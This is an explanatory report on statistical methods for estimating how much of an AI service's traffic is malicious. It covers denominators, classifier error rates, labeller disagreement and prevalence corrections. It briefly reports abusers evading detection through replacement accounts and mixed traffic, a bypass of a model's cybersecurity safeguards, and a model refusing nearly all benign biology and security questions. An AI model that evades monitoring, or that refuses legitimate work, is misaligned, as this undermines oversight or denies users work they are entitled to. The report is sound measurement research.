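# Estimating how much of an AI service's traffic is malicious

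## What is being counted, and the two denominators

Companies that run AI services, such as chatbots and the interfaces (APIs) that let other software call a model, forbid some uses, including fraud and writing malware. They look for these uses mostly with classifiers, programs that label each item of traffic as malicious or benign, and many companies publish what they found. Estimating the total amount of malicious use, detected or not, is a separate statistical problem. The methods for it come largely from epidemiology, survey sampling and wildlife counting, where researchers don't expect to observe every case.

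The number of accounts a provider bans doesn't show what share of the abuse it caught unless we also know how many abusive accounts there were. A million bans in six months would cover most of 1.2 million abusive accounts, but only 2% of 50 million. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave 1.45 million for the previous half-year. Neither figure comes with an estimate of the total number of abusive accounts.

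### Prevalence, and what it is a share of

The missing quantity is the prevalence of malicious use, meaning the share of all units in a stated population and period that are truly malicious. The term comes from medicine, where the unit is nearly always a person. *Measures of Risk*, a training text from the CDC, the US public health agency, defines prevalence as the proportion of people in a population who have a disease or attribute at a specified time or over a specified period. For an AI service, there are several possible units, and the choice can change the prevalence substantially.

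Take a service with 100 accounts on a single day. Ninety-nine belong to ordinary users, who hold four conversations each. The last belongs to someone who runs a phishing scam (emails that trick people into giving up their passwords). This person opens 104 conversations, 100 of them for the scam. Every conversation on the service has five messages, and in each scam conversation only one of the five asks for anything forbidden. The prevalence of malicious use that day is:

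- 1% by account (1 of 100)
- 20% by conversation (100 of 500)
- 4% by message (100 of 2,500)

All of these are correct. Someone who quotes "4%" or "20%" without the unit has said almost nothing.

Published figures differ by unit in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers users in distress rather than malicious users, but the same arithmetic applies. The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, it estimated 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is higher because one qualifying message is enough to count a user for the week, and that user may also send many ordinary messages.

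Automated abuse can have the opposite effect, because a small number of accounts can generate a lot of traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns of illicit distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. About 24,000 fraudulent accounts generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or some 670 per account. One of the campaigns generated 3.4 million exchanges through only hundreds of accounts. The 24,000 accounts would barely show in a ban count that runs to millions, but their 16 million exchanges would be more significant in a count of traffic.

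Social media companies have mostly settled on another unit, the view. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence at the image-sharing site Pinterest as the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. A post with a thousand views therefore counts a thousand times as much as a post with one, and a post that nobody saw doesn't count at all. The paper also describes a companion measure, the fraction of a day's active users who saw at least one violating item. Views are a suitable unit when the harm comes from people seeing the content, but they suit a chatbot less well because usually only one person sees a conversation, and that person may be the abuser.

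The choice of unit is more constrained when the purpose is to judge a detector. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised a well-known evaluation of software that detects network break-ins, partly for its choice of unit. The evaluation scored every system by session, meaning one connection between two machines, which is the wrong denominator for systems that judge each packet of data separately. McHugh argues that the proper unit is the information the system uses to decide whether to raise an alarm. By the same rule, an AI service should measure detection rates per message for a classifier that reads one message at a time and per conversation for one that reads whole conversations, and the two rates cannot be meaningfully compared.

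An estimate also needs to state its population, which might be the chat application alone or the API as well, and is almost always one company's traffic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work, so a prevalence for one service does not cover all the activity of the operation behind it. YouTube's Violative View Rate is a decent model for reporting these details, because Google's *Transparency Report* specifies the unit (views), the period (a quarter) and an exclusion (spam).

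Prevalence also depends on the period it covers. In the CDC text's example of 20 people followed for a year, seven of the 18 alive on 1 April were ill, a prevalence of 38.9%. Ten of the 20 were ill at some time during the year, a prevalence of 50%. The choice of period can change prevalence by account far more, because one person can open many accounts. If the provider of the 100-account service described earlier bans the scammer every night and the scammer opens a new account every morning, the prevalence by account is still 1% on any given day. Over a 30-day month, however, the service has had 99 ordinary accounts and 30 abusive ones, so the monthly prevalence by account is 23%, and the provider can report 30 bans, all of the same person. The prevalence by conversation is 20% over either period if everyone keeps to the same habits.

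### Two denominators

Prevalence is a fraction whose denominator is total traffic. This denominator is usually easy to find because providers already log requests for billing and engineering. When Dobi and colleagues can compute total views exactly from logs, they estimate only the numerator, the number of views of violating content.

The total number of malicious requests, which is the numerator in the malicious share of traffic, is also the denominator in a detector's catch rate. To say that a detector "catches 80% of malicious requests", a provider has to divide the number caught by that total, which no log records. A provider that has confirmed 8,000 malicious conversations has caught 80% of them if there were 10,000 and 20% if there were 40,000, and it can't tell which from the 8,000 alone.

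Dividing by a more convenient denominator can produce a figure that is easily misread. In 2021, after leaked documents led to press reports that Facebook's technology for detecting hate speech was inadequate, one of the disputed numbers was a "proactive rate" of over 97%. Rosen (2021), writing for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, explained that this was the share of removed hate speech that Facebook's own systems had found before any user reported it. The rate was 23.6% when the company began publishing it. It is not the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught, because the denominator includes only content that was found and removed. If a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 100 of them, 97 before any user reports them, its proactive rate is 97% even though it missed 900 posts. Rosen conceded that the rate does not show what the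 company misses, and asked readers to judge the company by prevalence, then about 0.05% of content views. Prevalence measures how much hate speech got through as a share of all views, so it is not a detection rate either.

### What a classifier gets right and wrong

A classifier that marks each unit as malicious or benign can correctly flag a malicious unit, correctly pass a benign one, wrongly pass a malicious one, or wrongly flag a benign one. The running example in this report is a service that handles 10,000,000 conversations a day, of which 10,000 are malicious, so the prevalence is 0.1%. Its classifier flags 80% of the malicious conversations and 0.5% of the benign ones.

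| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 49,950 | 57,950 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 9,940,050 | 9,942,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

"Truly malicious" means here that a careful expert review would reach that verdict, though experts do disagree. Four rates follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly malicious units that the classifier flags: 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. Recall and detection rate are other names for it.
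- The false positive rate is the share of truly benign units that the classifier flags: 49,950 of 9,990,000, or 0.5%. Medical writers tend to give its complement, specificity, which is 99.5% here.
- The flag rate is the share of all units that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: 57,950 of 10,000,000, or 0.58%. Epidemiologists call it apparent prevalence.
- Precision is the share of flagged units that are truly malicious: 8,000 of 57,950, or 13.8%.

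Sensitivity and precision have the same numerator, the 8,000 malicious conversations that were flagged, which is probably why people confuse them. A provider can estimate precision by having people review a sample of flagged conversations, but to estimate sensitivity it also has to estimate how many malicious conversations nobody flagged, which here is 2,000.

The flag rate ties the others together. In the notation of *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* it is a sum of two parts, which in words reads:

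flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.0008 + 0.004995, or 0.58%. The second part is more than six times the first, so a provider that published its flag rate as the rate of abuse would overstate abuse almost sixfold, even though the classifier misses a fifth of it.

Flag rates are less misleading when the condition being flagged is common. *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022) works through a hypothetical test on 225 people, 75 of them diseased. The test has a sensitivity of 93% and a false positive rate of 10%, twenty times that of the classifier above, yet the apparent prevalence is 38% against a true 33%. The two figures are close partly because there are only two healthy people for every diseased one, which limits the number of false positives relative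 to true ones. With 999 benign conversations for every malicious one, even a much lower false positive rate distorts the estimate far more.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so 20 records in a million are intrusive. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one benign record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. (Axelsson calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate", but it is not a detection rate in the sense used here.) In the running example, too, the false positive rate limits precision more than sensitivity does. Perfect sensitivity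 would raise precision only from 13.8% to 16.7%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 62%.

Axelsson had to assume the two intrusions a day, and acknowledged that real figures were hard to get and that the probabilities were subjective. The 10,000 malicious conversations in the running example are also an assumption, made so that estimates from later methods can be compared with a known value. A real provider would not have that value. It would see only the table's right-hand column, which shows 57,950 flags out of 10,000,000 conversations. Those totals fit the example's 10,000 malicious conversations, but they fit equally well a day with none and a false positive rate of 0.58%. They also fit a day with 50,000 malicious conversations, if the classifier caught half of them and wrongly flagged about 0.33% of the rest.

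### Why a disease is easier to count

Most of this is textbook epidemiology. Part of the rest of epidemiology also applies, but malicious traffic poses problems that most diseases do not.

Malicious traffic is rare, so even small errors in checking for it have a large effect. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller who wrongly flags just one benign item in 1,000 will produce a set of positives of which roughly half are false. Replacing the classifier with a far more careful reviewer therefore does not by itself solve the problem. It is also hard to measure how careful the reviewer is. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Andorra in which the test had been checked on 48 people with the disease and 48 without. A classifier with the running example's false positive rate would have better than a three-in-four chance of labelling 48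 benign conversations correctly, and would then appear to produce no false positives.

Intent is also hard to see, because a student and a thief can send the same request for help with a piece of code. In the distillation campaigns, Anthropic found that a typical prompt, which asked the model to act as an expert data analyst, could seem benign on its own. The campaigns became apparent from tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, sent by hundreds of coordinated accounts. A reviewer who drew one of those conversations at random would reasonably have marked it benign, and a larger sample would not have corrected that. User reports do not fill the gap either. Dobi and colleagues observe that some users do not report violating content because they were looking for it, and in a chatbot conversation the user who could best report the abuse is often the one committing it.

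The people being counted also change their behavior in response to the counting. Anthropic reports that when it banned an account in one of the networks that resell access to its models, a new account took its place. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect. Replacement accounts raise the number of bans even when no new abuser has arrived, and mixing lowers the share of an account's traffic that looks suspicious. A sensitivity that the provider measured last month, on the abusers it knew about then, may no longer hold for abusers who have since learned what gets an account banned.

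## Deciding which requests are malicious

The running example assumes 10,000 malicious conversations, but a real provider has to rely on reference labels, which are the verdicts it treats as true when it checks a classifier. To produce them, someone writes a definition of malicious, and then people or language models apply it to a set of conversations. Either step can change the estimated prevalence severalfold.

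### Four meanings of "malicious"

Reports on misuse tend to run four things together:

- Harmful intent: the user is trying to cause harm or to get the means of causing it.
- Harmful content: harmful material appears somewhere in the conversation.
- A breach of policy: the user breaks one of the provider's rules.
- A restricted subject: the conversation touches on a topic that the provider has closed off, whatever the user wants with it.

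Harmful intent often occurs without harmful content, and vice versa. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, label the two separately. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread shows no harmful intent, but the summary will contain harassment if the thread does. A security team looking for repeat abusers would want to count the refused request, while the operator of a consumer chatbot may care only about what the chatbot shows users.

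The two counts can differ greatly. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses went along with a malicious intent. The prompts came from test collections full of attacks, so neither figure estimates the rate on a real service. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% to 6.2% across the models. A provider that defines malicious use by the content of responses would therefore measure a lower prevalence after switching to a model that refuses more, even if its users' requests stayed the same.

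A request can breach policy without harmful intent or harmful content. OpenAI's terms for its Daybreak security tools count dual-use work as cyber abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorization, or exceeds it. A security tester who exceeds the scope of a contract by honest mistake is in breach. A company that shares its Daybreak access with a customer is also in breach, even if the customer's requests are innocent.

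Restricted subjects usually include the most benign traffic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model. The model's cybersecurity restrictions drew similar complaints. SC Media quoted an IBM security researcher who said that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to the subject, including a request to read a blog post. A count of such blocks probably reflects how many people are interested in biology or security more than how many mean harm.

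A definition that uses only one of these meanings can still be broad or narrow. The annotators' instructions in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) define a malicious request by its likely purpose, and they include both attempts to obtain trade secrets and "subtly inappropriate" requests with clear harmful intent. A provider worried mainly about weapons and malware would leave out most of these.

### Dual use, and where the line falls

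Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning knowledge or work that can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic's August 2026 account of its biology safeguards gives two examples. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

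The account sorts biology requests on a scale from clearly harmful, through dual-use and very likely benign, to clearly benign. Fable's classifiers are meant to catch everything clearly harmful or dual-use. They also catch some very likely benign requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. The August update narrowed the margin, and in Anthropic's tests these fallbacks fell by about 85%, even though what users wanted had not changed.

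The safety margin is a decision about what to block, and nobody claims that the requests inside it are malicious. It is much less clear whether dual-use requests should count as malicious. Suppose the 10,000,000 conversations in the running example fall along Anthropic's scale as follows. The numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the 10,000 conversations with harmful intent that the example assumes.

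| Group | Conversations | With harmful intent | Prevalence if this group and those above it count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.04% |
| Dual-use | 16,000 | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| Very likely benign | 80,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Clearly benign | 9,900,000 | 0 | not meaningful |

A provider that counts only clearly harmful conversations would report a prevalence of 0.04%. If it also counts dual-use conversations, it would report 0.2%. Both definitions are reasonable, since using the narrow one avoids counting vaccine researchers as abusers, while using the broad one includes the 6,000 dual-use conversations in which the user does mean harm. A provider that blocked the whole safety margin and mistakenly counted every blocked conversation as malicious would report 1%.

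In the running example, 0.1% is the prevalence of harmful intent. This is arguably the figure most people want, but intent is the hardest definition to apply, because a labeller would have to pick 6,000 conversations out of 16,000 that look much alike. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a count of clearly harmful requests is likely to miss the most skilled abusers.

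### What the text of a request leaves out

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix their own code or attack code taken from someone else. The rest of the conversation sometimes shows which. Berlin and Swanda label whole conversations because some attackers work toward a harmful answer over many turns, and a response that looks harmless alone can be harmful given what came before it. Sometimes only the account history helps, as it did with the distillation campaigns against Claude.

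Context can also make a message look less toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) discusses a set of replies that readers posted under news articles. Raters who saw each reply alone called 7.2% of them toxic. Other raters, who also saw the comment being answered, called only 1.2% toxic.

Authorised security testing is particularly hard to classify. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and the testers write exploits, steal passwords and move from machine to machine as an intruder would. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It puts penetration testing in the high-risk dual-use group because the work is meant to imitate an attack. According to Anthropic, a legitimate test differs from a crime in who does the work and under what authorisation.

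A labeller can't reliably tell from the text whether a request is authorised, since an attacker can claim to have permission. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a publicly documented software flaw. If the user has default access, the system flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and suggests applying for authorised access. Users OpenAI has vetted get fewer refusals for this kind of work. A reviewer who sees only the text could therefore disagree with one who also sees the account's status about every penetration test on the service. And if the definition of malicious use depends on authorisation, each newly approved tester lowers the measured prevalence even if the traffic doesn't change.

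### How much human reviewers disagree

Two annotators can agree on most conversations and still give quite different estimates of prevalence. Mishra and colleagues had two annotators label the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. The annotators agreed on 93% of the pairs, mostly benign ones, but one marked 161 pairs (15.3%) as harmful and the other marked 103 (9.8%). Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of percentage agreement. It is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For these two annotators, it was 0.66.

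Agreement is worse on borderline cases. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected prompts that were hard for a set of classifiers to label and asked annotators to infer the user's intent from the prompt alone. The annotators' kappa was 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, and their labels matched the source dataset's labels only 72% of the time. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such cases, but in the running example the prevalence depends almost entirely on how reviewers label the 16,000 dual-use conversations, which make up only 0.16% of the traffic.

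More detailed rules help, up to a point. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco wrote long definitions for each category of harm, including one for harassment that runs to over 300 lines. They had human annotators and large language models (LLMs) use these definitions to classify conversations from a safety benchmark. Three people disagreed on 23 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, but on 301 per 1,000 for non-violent crime, which includes everything from copyright infringement to hacking. Three LLMs using the same definition of non-violent crime disagreed on only 84 per 1,000. Some of the human errors came from annotators choosing a neighbouring category or reacting to alarming words without applying the rules.

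Berlin and Swanda also tried the long definitions on real ChatGPT conversations, where the leading LLMs disagreed with each other on fewer than 3 in 1,000. This consistency is impressive, but the prevalence in the running example is only 1 in 1,000, so even that much disagreement could exceed it. Most of the disagreements they checked by hand were ambiguous. A human could settle them only by already having a view on how suspicious to be of users, which the definitions did not supply.

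In some datasets, human annotators see models' predictions before finalizing the labels. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test set of conversations with AI companions, the initial kappa between the human annotator and the models was 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels alongside the models' predictions and finalized them. This may well have corrected mistakes, but it makes any later agreement between a model and those labels weaker evidence that the model is right.

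### When a language model does the labelling

People can't read millions of conversations, so companies increasingly use LLMs to do it. Anthropic, for example, uses its own models to grade responses in its safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check. In October 2026 Yue and Vance showed how much changing the labeller can alter a measured rate. They studied toxicity in online comments, which most earlier researchers had measured with Perspective, a Google tool that shuts down at the end of 2026.

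Yue and Vance's main dataset has 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd workers, usually four per comment, had rated the comments' toxicity. They count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. Yue and Vance then asked several LLMs the same question, with the same definitions.

| Labeller | Comments called toxic |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% |
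| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (on a sample of about 61,000) | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% |

On the same comments, the measured toxicity rate was about three times as high with Haiku as with the crowd, and more than seven times as high with Qwen. The LLMs' errors also followed a pattern, so comparing only figures from the same model may not be enough, as it might be if the LLMs merely had a lower threshold for toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" (or a related form such as "your") and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%.

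Yue and Vance rewrote about 24,000 comments in the third person to test whether the word "you" itself caused the excess false positives. Haiku's false positive rate across the sample fell from 18.8% to 15.8%, so "you" was one cause of the excess but not the main one. The word distorted trends more. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, and Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling slightly. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased this distortion.

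This bias may not carry over to AI services, since the presence of "you" did not raise Haiku's false positive rate in dialogues between people and chatbots. A provider would have to check its own traffic for similar biases, perhaps a tendency to flag any conversation that contains code or names a disease. The wording of the question also affects how much is flagged. On a set of Reddit conversations, Haiku flagged 47.6% of comments when asked about toxicity and 14.8% when asked about hate speech.

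### Working without a perfect label

The simplest remedy is to take a majority vote. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. This gain depends largely on independence, and LLMs' errors are not very independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that LLMs share training data, model families and later stages of training.

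Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine LLMs from seven families. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = number of labellers ÷ (1 + (number of labellers − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

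Nine labellers with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent labellers. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. All nine labellers were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even the panel's unanimous labels were right only 90.9% of the time.

Latent class models are a more ambitious approach. They treat the true label as hidden and estimate the prevalence and every labeller's error rates together, from the pattern of agreement alone. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for clinicians who had assessed the same patients differently. With three labellers, each conversation gets one of eight patterns of flags, from no flags to all three. The model predicts how common each pattern should be. For three flags the prediction is:

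share flagged by all three = prevalence × s₁s₂s₃ + (1 − prevalence) × f₁f₂f₃

Here s₁ and f₁ are the first labeller's sensitivity and false positive rate, and so on. There are just enough independent shares to solve for all seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three false positive rates), since the eight shares must add up to 100% and so only seven are independent. Two labellers would leave five unknowns and only three independent shares. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two labellers are enough if they label two populations with different prevalences, such as app and API traffic, and have the same error rates in both. This gives six unknowns and six independent shares.

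Multiplying s₁, s₂ and s₃ together is valid only under conditional independence, the assumption that once we know whether a conversation is malicious, knowing one labeller's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Suppose three LLMs judge the running example and cannot tell legitimate dual-use work from abuse. Each flags 90% of the 20,000 clearly harmful or dual-use conversations, with independent misses, and flags nothing else. A latent class model would fit these data perfectly, but its hidden class would be conversations that look like attacks. Its estimates would be a prevalence of 0.2%, a sensitivity of 90% and no false positives. By the standard of harmful intent, the prevalence is 0.1% and each labeller has wrongly flagged about 9,000 conversations. A majority vote would give nearly the same overestimate, and so would a panel of thirty such labellers. Shared errors could also make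 the estimate too low, if the labellers all missed the same well-disguised abuse.

Asking one model repeatedly is no substitute for using independent labellers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated answers about the same item were strongly correlated, which caused the standard latent class model to produce biased estimates and understate their uncertainty. The paper adds a parameter to account for that correlation, but an error that the model makes every time still looks like a correct answer.

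Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assuming independence, any pattern of flags is compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 100% if the labellers might be flagging malicious and benign items at the same rates. Assuming that malicious items get at least as many flags as benign ones doesn't help, because the rates could still be equal. The missing information has to come from a sample that experts have checked.

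Such a sample can put limits on the prevalence without assuming independence. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses, of which experts judged 65% to be toxic. Three LLMs had flagged between 27% and 56% of the responses. From the checked data, the researchers estimated with reasonable confidence that the best of the three, GPT-4, caught at least 75.5% of toxic responses and correctly passed at least 82.3% of the others. Together with GPT-4's flag rate of 56%, those limits put the prevalence between 47% and 74%. The range is wide, but it contains the experts' figure of 65%, while the raw flag rates were all at least 9 percentage points too low.

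A lower bound on prevalence is harder to establish when abuse is rare. If the provider in the running example knew only that its sensitivity was at least 70% and its false positive rate at most 0.6%, its flag rate of 0.58% would be consistent with any prevalence from zero to 0.83%. The checked sample also has to resemble the traffic being estimated. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an LLM judge's error rates can depend on the material it reads, and recommends reporting a set of possible values wherever the checked data don't cover the target traffic.

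Limits of this kind deal with labelling errors under one definition. To show how much the definition matters, a provider can report several prevalences side by side, such as 0.04% for clearly harmful conversations and 0.2% with dual use included. This takes little extra work if the labellers record enough detail from the start. Berlin and Swanda's separate labels for intent and content would allow it, and so would the four-point scale that Ferrao and colleagues gave their annotators, which runs from completely safe to completely harmful with two uncertain grades between. A single yes-or-no label can't be split into finer categories afterwards. A larger sample would not narrow the resulting range, as it would a margin of error, because the two figures count different sets of conversations.

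## Correcting a count of flagged requests

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to run a classifier over all of the traffic and report the share it flags, a method researchers call classify and count. It needs no expert labels, which is probably why flag counts appear so often in public statements about abuse. But false positives raise the flag rate, which is why it is nearly six times the true prevalence in the running example. Missed abuse lowers the flag rate, and for this classifier the two errors cancel at a prevalence of about 2.4%. The flag rate is too high when prevalence is below that level and too low when it is above.

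Flag rates are also a poor guide to trends. If abuse in the example doubled to 20,000 conversations, the flag rate would rise only from 0.58% to 0.66%, because most flags come from benign conversations and their number would hardly change. A modest improvement to the classifier at the same time could hide the increase.

### The trigger rate of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic has changed the model's classifiers several times and described the changes. Anthropic wrote in its launch post of 9 June 2026 that the safeguards triggered, on average, in under 5% of sessions. The classifiers target requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. The figure includes every session in which a classifier fired, rightly or wrongly, so it is a flag rate per session.

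Three changes followed within three months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the first, a new classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The second was Anthropic's August update to the biology classifier, which cut fallbacks by 85%. The third was a new version of the model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because the company now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Some requests therefore stopped being flagged because the rules had changed, without the classifier becoming any more accurate.

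None of these changes is evidence of how many people were trying to misuse the model. Suppose safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions at launch, and biology accounted for half of those. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the rate to 2.3%, and anyone who took that rate as the prevalence of abuse would conclude that abuse had fallen by more than 40%.

In August the 85% figure described biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September Anthropic applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If flags on dual-use research stayed about the same, both statements can be true only if flags on that research were a very small share of the original total.

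SecurityBrief quoted a security practitioner who mistook the launch figure for a "roughly 5% false-positive rate". Mistaking it for the rate of abuse would be a bigger error, because when abuse is rare, most flags are false and the flag rate is close to the false positive rate (0.58% against 0.50% in the running example). Benchmark tests are an extreme case. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Presumably nobody running the tests meant any harm, so the prevalence of abuse was zero, but classify and count would have estimated it at about 8%.

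A flag may not reflect what the user asked for. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns that files, search results and stored memory can trigger a block. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, so the same traffic would produce different flag rates on the two models. The classifier can also change who uses the service. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If the benign users who are flagged most often stop using the service, the flag rate falls even though the classifier and the abusers are the same.

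We can't estimate prevalence from the trigger rate without the classifiers' false positive and false negative rates on live sessions, and the launch post gives neither. If the classifiers flagged 4% of sessions and caught 80% of the malicious ones, the prevalence could have been anywhere from zero (if all the flags were false) to 5% (if none were).

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

When the error rates are known, the correction takes one line of algebra. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Collecting the two prevalence terms in the flag rate equation from the first section gives

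flag rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × prevalence

and solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If all 10,000,000 conversations in the running example were benign, the classifier would flag 50,000 of them. It flags 57,950, which is 7,950 more. Replacing one benign conversation with a malicious one raises the expected number of flags by 0.795, because the chance of a flag goes from 0.5% to 80%. Dividing 7,950 by 0.795 gives 10,000 malicious conversations, or 0.1%, which is the true share in the example.

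The result is exact because the error rates were exact. The estimate depends on a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight error in the false positive rate can throw it off by more than that difference. The table shows what happens if the provider wrongly believes that its false positive rate is 0.50%.

| Actual false positive rate | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated malicious conversations |
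|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 0.63% | 0.16% | 16,300 |
| 0.50% | 0.58% | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 0.45% | 0.53% | 0.04% | 3,700 |
| 0.40% | 0.48% | −0.03% | −2,600 |

The true number is 10,000 in every row. Errors in the sensitivity distort the estimate much less here. If the classifier caught 70% of malicious conversations but the provider believed it caught 80%, the estimate would be 0.087%.

The false positive rate can easily be off by 0.05 points, because it depends on what benign users talk about. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Questions on most other subjects presumably passed. For a less extreme case, suppose that 4% of benign conversations in the running example concern such subjects, and that the classifier flags 10% of them and about 0.1% of the rest. This gives the overall rate of 0.50%.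 If a new university term raises their share from 4% to 4.5%, the false positive rate rises to 0.55%, and the provider reports 60% more abuse.

### How many labels it takes

A provider has to estimate the false positive rate from conversations that reviewers have labelled benign. The standard error of a proportion f measured on b conversations is the square root of f(1 − f)/b. To measure a rate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the provider needs about 500,000 conversations. At a minute each, that is more than 8,000 hours of reading, though choosing better which conversations to label can greatly reduce it. Even with that standard error, the 95% interval for prevalence would run from about 0.075% to 0.125%, before allowing for any other source of error.

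The other sources are usually smaller. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate when the provider has to estimate everything. Writing P for prevalence, F for the flag rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, it is

variance ≈ [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × f(1 − f)/b + P² × s(1 − s)/m] ÷ (s − f)²

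The first term is the uncertainty from measuring the flag rate on n conversations. The second comes from measuring the false positive rate on b benign conversations, and the third from measuring the sensitivity on m malicious ones. When prevalence is low, the factor P² makes the third term tiny, but the factor (1 − P)² barely reduces the second. With 10,000 benign and 100 malicious labeled conversations, the estimate in the running example has a standard error of 0.089 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. Uncertainty about the sensitivity alone would produce a standard error of only 0.005 points.

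Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula with some adjustments for small samples. The main one is to add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each set of labels. A provider that saw no false positives in 48 benign conversations would then enter a false positive rate of 1 in 50, rather than exactly zero with no uncertainty. In the running example, the adjusted 95% interval is zero to about 0.27% with 10,000 benign labels, and about 0.07% to 0.13% with 500,000.

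### Estimates below zero

The estimated prevalence can fall below zero by chance, even though a negative prevalence is impossible. In the running example, this will happen about one time in seven if the provider measures its false positive rate on 10,000 benign conversations.

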